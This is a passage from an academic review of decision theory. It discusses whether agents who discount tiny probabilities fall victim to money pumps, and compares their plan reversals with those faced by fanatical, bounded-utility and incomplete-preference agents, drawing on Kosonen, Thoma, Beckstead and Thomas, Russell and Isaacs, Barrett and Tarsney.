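Lowering the threshold does not remove the problem for the resolute agent, though. Suppose t is 1 in 10,000 and the choice between nothing and the coin toss arises with that probability. The agent now ignores a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing $1 million, which is easier to sympathise with. But if the choice arises, the toss is as bad as before, and the resolute agent must still accept it. The objection to resolute choice is therefore more than a restatement of the disputed preference, because even someone who finds the original plan tolerable can think it mad to carry out the plan when the chance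 of losing $1 million is one half.

### Narrower rules

A discounter might look for a rule that forbids only the choices that lead to trouble, without requiring the agent to keep to its plans. Ahmed proposed such a rule, self-regulation, for agents with cyclic preferences. Under this rule, an agent should avoid, if possible, any option that may lead through its own later rational choices to an outcome it would not now choose. Kosonen applies the rule to plans instead of outcomes because the pumps here involve chance. In the pump for gains, paying the 50p leads the agent to follow a plan that it ranks below keeping the £100 for free. Refusing leads to the swap, which it ranks lower still. It cannot avoid both, so the rule gives no guidance and the agent pays.

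A simpler rule forbids paying for a plan that one could keep for free. This blocks the 50p payment and, in the version with losses, leaves the agent free to refuse the coin toss later. Kosonen gives a counterexample with three options. Suppose the agent starts with the plan that ends in the lottery ticket and can keep it or exchange it for a 0.01 chance of £100 in one of two ways. One exchange costs 25p, but if the machine draws 100, someone will offer the ticket back. The other costs 50p and has no later offer. The agent predicts that it would take the ticket back after the 25p exchange, so it chooses the 50p one. The rule permits this payment because the agent did not already have the chance of £100, but the agent has paid twice as much as it needed to.

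The agent could broaden the rule to forbid any plan it could obtain for less. It then refuses both exchanges and keeps its original plan, which includes the ticket. Kosonen finds this hard to justify, because the agent considers the original plan worse than the one the rule forbids. It seems arbitrary to rule out overpaying while permitting a result the agent likes even less.

In any case, a small change to the probabilities avoids both rules. If the 50p in the original pump buys a 0.010001 chance of £100 instead of a 0.01 chance, the agent is no longer paying for something it could have had free or more cheaply. Neither rule then applies, even though the agent itself values the improvement at only a hundredth of a penny.

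The last proposal changes the preferences themselves. An agent could discount gains and losses relative to what it already holds, comparing each option with its current holding state by state. Suppose that, in the version with losses, it starts with the plan to toss. Changing to the plan to take nothing gives it a 0.01 chance of being $1 million better off and a 0.01 chance of being $1 worse off. It ignores both chances, the tie-break favours taking nothing, and the reversal disappears. But this depends on the agent's starting point. If it holds nothing at first and someone offers it the plan to toss, the earlier figures apply. Before the draw, it again prefers the plan to toss, expects to abandon it, and pays half a cent to prevent that.

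### Whether the loss proves anything

These replies all try to change what the discounter does. Thoma, in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), argues that this kind of objection fails for a more general reason. Separability requires that an agent's evaluation of what happens in one event not depend on what happens in another. The discounter violates separability by violating Independence, which is one version of it.

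Thoma's example is Frieda, who has the preferences of the Allais paradox. She would take $1 million for sure over a lottery with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. She would also take a 10 percent chance of $5 million over an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Suppose the second choice depends on a draw from 100 tickets, 89 of which win nothing under either option, and she learns before choosing that one of the other eleven has been drawn. She can now have $1 million for sure or a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, and she takes the sure million. She has then carried out the plan she liked less, and she would have paid beforehand to prevent it.

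According to Thoma, whether that is irrational depends on which of Frieda's attitudes define her ends. If she cares about prospects in their own right, she serves her ends as they stand at each point, and nobody can show that she has made a mistake. If she cares only about outcomes and values prospects as means to them, taking a sure loss is a mistake. But she can avoid it by keeping to her original plan, because she has no independent reason to follow her later attitude to the remaining prospects. On either view, the argument does not show that she must give up her preferences.

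A discounter who uses the first half of this dilemma can no longer criticise the fanatic. If attitudes to prospects are ends in themselves, paying half a cent to be forced into the coin toss may be beyond criticism, but so is the fanatic's fondness for long shots. Thoma holds that on this view we cannot defend even the least controversial principles of choice under uncertainty. Smith might be able to accept that, since he claims only that discounting is permissible. Monton could not easily accept it, because he thinks that people ought to discount, and his own objection to maximising expected utility is about the outcomes it leads to.

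If only outcomes matter, discounters have to keep to their plan, even though that means risking $1 million on a coin toss to win a dollar. By contrast, keeping to her plan requires Frieda to pass up $1 million for a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which plenty of sensible people would do anyway. Kosonen therefore thinks that the pumps should worry discounters even if they reject Independence because of the Allais paradox, since Frieda can use resolute choice as a defence and they cannot.

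## Whether rival theories keep to their plans

Even if discounters cannot excuse their reversal by pointing to the Allais paradox, they can still ask whether rival theories do better. The objection is no reason to prefer a rival theory whose followers reverse their plans just as badly.

### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory has to accept something implausible about small probabilities. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts their probability by only 0.1 percent, so each looks well worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

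Someone who refuses one of the trades, however large the devil makes the payoff, is timid, meaning that they let a slight drop in probability outweigh any gain. Someone who prefers the last ticket to the first is reckless, or fanatical. The only other possibility is to prefer each ticket to the one before but not the last to the first. This violates transitivity, the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Beckstead and Thomas say little about this option. It seems unlikely to prevent exploitation, because an agent who likes every trade but prefers the first ticket to the last will make all 50,000 trades and then pay to get the first ticket back.

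Discounters are timid only near the threshold. With Monton's threshold, an agent who uses stochastic discounting accepts more than 35,000 trades before refusing one, and by then is almost certain to die that night anyway.

Tail discounting agrees closely with expected value theory when probabilities are moderate, which Beckstead and Thomas count in its favour. Near the threshold, however, it gives tiny changes in probability enormous weight. Suppose one project would create 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability one trillionth of a percent below the threshold, and another would create a single life with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher than the first. Tail discounting ranks the second project at least as high as the first. The same holds for harms, so an agent would accept almost unlimited suffering with a probability just below the threshold to avoid slight suffering with a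 probability just above it.

Their other main objection concerns places that the agent cannot affect. Suppose an agent can create some lives with a tiny probability q, or a trillion times as many with a probability p that is more than a trillion times greater. The second option seems obviously better. But suppose also that a distant galaxy will contain as many lives as the first option would create if and only if the second option would succeed. If p is just below the threshold and p + q just above it, the first option raises the total chance of that many lives above the threshold. The second makes the best outcome much better but leaves its probability too low to count. A galaxy that neither option affects thus makes tail discounting favour the first option.

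None of these objections is about dynamic inconsistency. The dying person learns nothing between the devil's trades and could rank all the tickets before making any trade. Beckstead and Thomas come closest to a dynamic case with a pair of independent St Petersburg games. Whatever one game pays, a reckless agent would trade the winnings for the other game, although neither game was better beforehand. This counts against recklessness, and they note that the timid theories they discuss avoid this problem.

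### The fanatic's reversal

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) turn the pair of games into a money pump. Their agent, Lin, values each additional dollar equally and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game. She therefore values the game above any finite sum of money, although it can pay only a finite sum. Whatever it pays, she will prefer to swap her winnings for a ticket to a new game, even if the swap costs her $100.

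Suppose someone is coming to tell Lin her result and then offer her that swap, and she can pay $50 to avoid the meeting. She does not yet know how either game will turn out, so the two tickets are equally good. She predicts that she would accept the swap, which would leave her with the other ticket and $100 poorer. Keeping her own ticket and losing $50 is better, so she pays. But she could have kept her ticket for free by going to the meeting and saying no.

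The swap she fears is a poor bet by ordinary standards. If her ticket has paid $16, she gains from the swap only when the new game pays at least $128, which has a probability of 1 in 64.

Lin also loses money if she does not look ahead. In another version, she spends $50 on a trip to exchange her ticket for someone else's ticket plus $100. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has paid only $16. She no longer wants the exchange and goes home with her old ticket, $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had paid.

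The problem also arises for people who don't maximise expected money. Beckstead and Thomas show how to build a similar game for any reckless agent whose preferences are transitive and respect dominance. The first prize can be anything, and each later prize xₙ is so good that a 1/2ⁿ chance of it is better than the previous prize for sure. Recklessness guarantees that such prizes exist. A game that offers every xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is then better than any prize it could give.

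Fanatics can reply that this reversal needs infinitely many possible prizes. If the St Petersburg game stopped after 40 flips, it would be worth $40 to Lin, and she would not pay $100 for a fresh one. If she had won $64, she would keep it. An average of finitely many prizes cannot exceed all of them, so some possible result must be at least as good as the game. The discounter's reversal, by contrast, required only learning whether a machine had drawn the number 100.

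Decision theorists describe this difference with the sure-thing principle, which Leonard Savage introduced in the 1950s. Roughly, if one option is at least as good as another whatever the answer to some question, then it is at least as good before anyone knows the answer. Discounting violates this principle even for questions with finitely many answers. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, points out that fanaticism is compatible with the finite version and conflicts only with its extension to questions with infinitely many answers.

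It is less clear how much this helps the fanatic. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the finite principle support the infinite one just as well. If it is irrational to let new information lead one to follow a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another, it should not matter how many things one might have learned. Questions with infinitely many answers are also quite ordinary. Before someone looks out of the window, for example, no finite list covers exactly what they might see. A fanatic who uses money pumps against discounters therefore needs a reason to disregard the money pump that affects fanatics.

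Resolute choice might provide a defence. Russell and Isaacs reject it because Lin would then be following decision theory only when she adopts her plan, and not in any later choice. But being resolute would be much easier for her than for the discounter. She would only have to keep her $16, as most people would anyway, rather than pay $100 for another game. A resolute discounter may have to risk $1 million on a coin toss to win a dollar.

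Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) defends theories that reject fanaticism. Barrett argues that the objections to these theories, including those about consistency over time, either affect only some of them or raise nearly identical problems for fanatics. Lin's case partly supports him, since she too pays to avoid her own later choice. But a fanatic can still say that the discounter's problem is worse because it arises with only a few outcomes.

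Barrett is most attracted to a version of discounting that ignores tiny chances of making an enormous difference, rather than tiny chances that things turn out enormously well. This stops even a believer who hopes for heaven from paying Pascal's mugger, but it does not remove the discounter's reversal. In the £1 million ticket case, the agent starts with nothing, so the difference each plan makes is the same as its payout.

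### Ignoring what one knows to be false

An agent can also avoid long shots without a probability threshold, by ignoring possibilities it knows will not happen. For instance, it might know that Pascal's mugger will not deliver, and maximise expected utility over the remaining possibilities.

Kosonen describes a counterexample from her work with Tomi Francis. A jackpot ticket pays a great prize for guessing all seven numbers in a lottery, and a modest ticket pays a smaller prize for guessing at least five. If an agent knows that the jackpot ticket will not win but does not know this about the modest ticket, the jackpot ticket is worthless to the agent, who therefore prefers the modest one.

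The agent holds the modest ticket and knows that, if it has at least five numbers right, someone will offer to exchange it for the jackpot ticket. If that happens, only two more numbers need to be right, and the agent no longer knows that they are wrong, so it would accept the exchange. Expecting this, the agent pays beforehand to have the offer withdrawn, although it could turn the offer down for free. The agent loses its knowledge when it gets the new evidence, much as the machine's draw raises a probability above the discounter's threshold.

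The reversal might not arise if anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Kosonen suggests that an agent who satisfies this principle cannot know that the jackpot ticket will lose while being unsure whether new evidence will take that knowledge away. If the agent does not know that the jackpot ticket will lose, the ticket has some value from the start. If the agent does know this, it also knows that it will not guess five numbers, so both tickets are worthless.

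Both possibilities raise problems for the theory. If nobody can know that a lottery ticket will lose, the theory no longer rules out long shots in general. If an agent must know that it will not guess five numbers in order to know that it will not guess seven, the same reasoning seems to apply to smaller numbers, because guessing four might undermine its knowledge that it will not guess five. The agent could then have to know in advance that it will do badly in almost any lottery.

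### A ceiling on utility

Expected utility theory avoids all these reversals if utility is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad any outcome can be. The theory satisfies Independence, which rules out the discounter's reversal. Lin's reversal cannot arise because no game is better than every one of its possible outcomes.

Suppose, for example, that the utility of winning x dollars is 1 − 1/x, for sums of at least a dollar. Utility then rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The St Petersburg game pays 2ⁿ dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its expected utility is

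(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) − (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3,

which is the utility of $3. Someone who has won $2 would swap it for a fresh game, but someone who has won $4 or more would not. The agent no longer knows in advance that it will want to swap whatever happens.

Bounded utility is sufficient for this but not necessary. Russell and Isaacs show that it is enough to rule out endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from a fixed baseline. In their example, Maggie prefers any increase in her chance of visiting the aquarium to any chance of visiting the park. No real-valued utility function fits her preferences, but the only possible outcomes are the aquarium, the park and staying at home, which are too few to produce such a series. She therefore keeps to her plans, even though she would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for a one-in-a-quadrillion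 chance of the aquarium.

The main drawback of bounded utility is timidity. As Kosonen points out, it implies that saving some very large number of lives for sure is better than saving any larger number with a probability of almost one. Timidity also arises when no outcome is improbable. Beckstead and Thomas compare two prospects that depend on a fair coin. One gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years already bring utility close enough to its upper bound, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years. Tail discounting handles this case better, because neither heads nor tails is improbable.

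Bounded utility can also make choices depend on distant facts. In one of Barrett's examples, an agent is almost certainly in a world with 10¹⁰ happy lives, but has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of being the only one there. The agent can either add 10⁶⁰ lives if the world is big or add one life if it is small. If the utility of 10¹⁰ lives is close enough to the upper bound, trying to add the one life has the higher expected utility. Barrett considers this worse than fanaticism, since the agent prefers a tiny chance of a tiny gain to a near certainty of an enormous one.

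Russell notes that one can give nearby and distant events separate bounded utilities and add them, rather than applying one bounded function to their total value. What has happened in another galaxy then doesn't affect which local option is best. But that galaxy's utility can get so close to its limit that no improvement there could make up for a large loss here, even if the improvement involves vastly more lives. Russell finds both approaches strange.

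Russell and Isaacs discuss a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Methuselah would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, provided the extension was long enough. His preferences seem reasonable, yet they lead to the same money pump as Lin's. Russell and Isaacs say they are not sure what to conclude.

### Small shifts in probability

A discounter might accept some dynamic inconsistency to avoid fanaticism, but Tarsney argues that discounting does not fully avoid it. Suppose, for example, that one option gives a 49.9 percent chance of 1,000 units of value plus 1 further unit for sure, and another gives a 50.1 percent chance of 1,000 units and otherwise nothing. Choosing the second means giving up a sure gain for a slightly better chance of the large prize. If the improvement in probability is made arbitrarily small and the prize is increased to match,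 this choice seems just as fanatical as paying Pascal's mugger. But tail discounting still favours the second option, as expected value theory does, because neither outcome is improbable.

According to Tarsney, most real decisions resemble this one. A vote, for instance, slightly changes a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. He proves that avoiding fanaticism in all such cases requires giving up at least one of three principles: that preferences do not form a cycle, that a weak form of dominance holds, and that any outcome can be made better or worse. Tail discounting and bounded utility satisfy all three, so neither avoids fanaticism completely. This weakens the case for accepting the discounter's reversals, because discounting protects against long shots mainly when the prize would otherwise be very improbable.

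Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow incomplete preferences, so that an agent can lack a preference between the long shot and the sure thing without regarding them as equally good. But incomplete preferences can also change when the agent learns something. In an example Russell discusses, someone has no preference between a wilderness hike and a one-person show, even if one of them comes with a free sticker. One plan is to toss a coin and take the hike with a sticker on heads or see the show on tails. The other is to see the show on heads or take the hike without a sticker on tails. The first plan is better, because it offers the same chances of each activity plus a chance of a sticker. Yet once the coin has landed, on either side, the person has no preference between what the two plans offer. Russell notes that a similar argument applies to incomplete preferences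 between prospects, the kind Tarsney has in mind. This change is milder than the discounter's, since the person never comes to prefer the plan they ranked lower, but it takes only a single coin toss.
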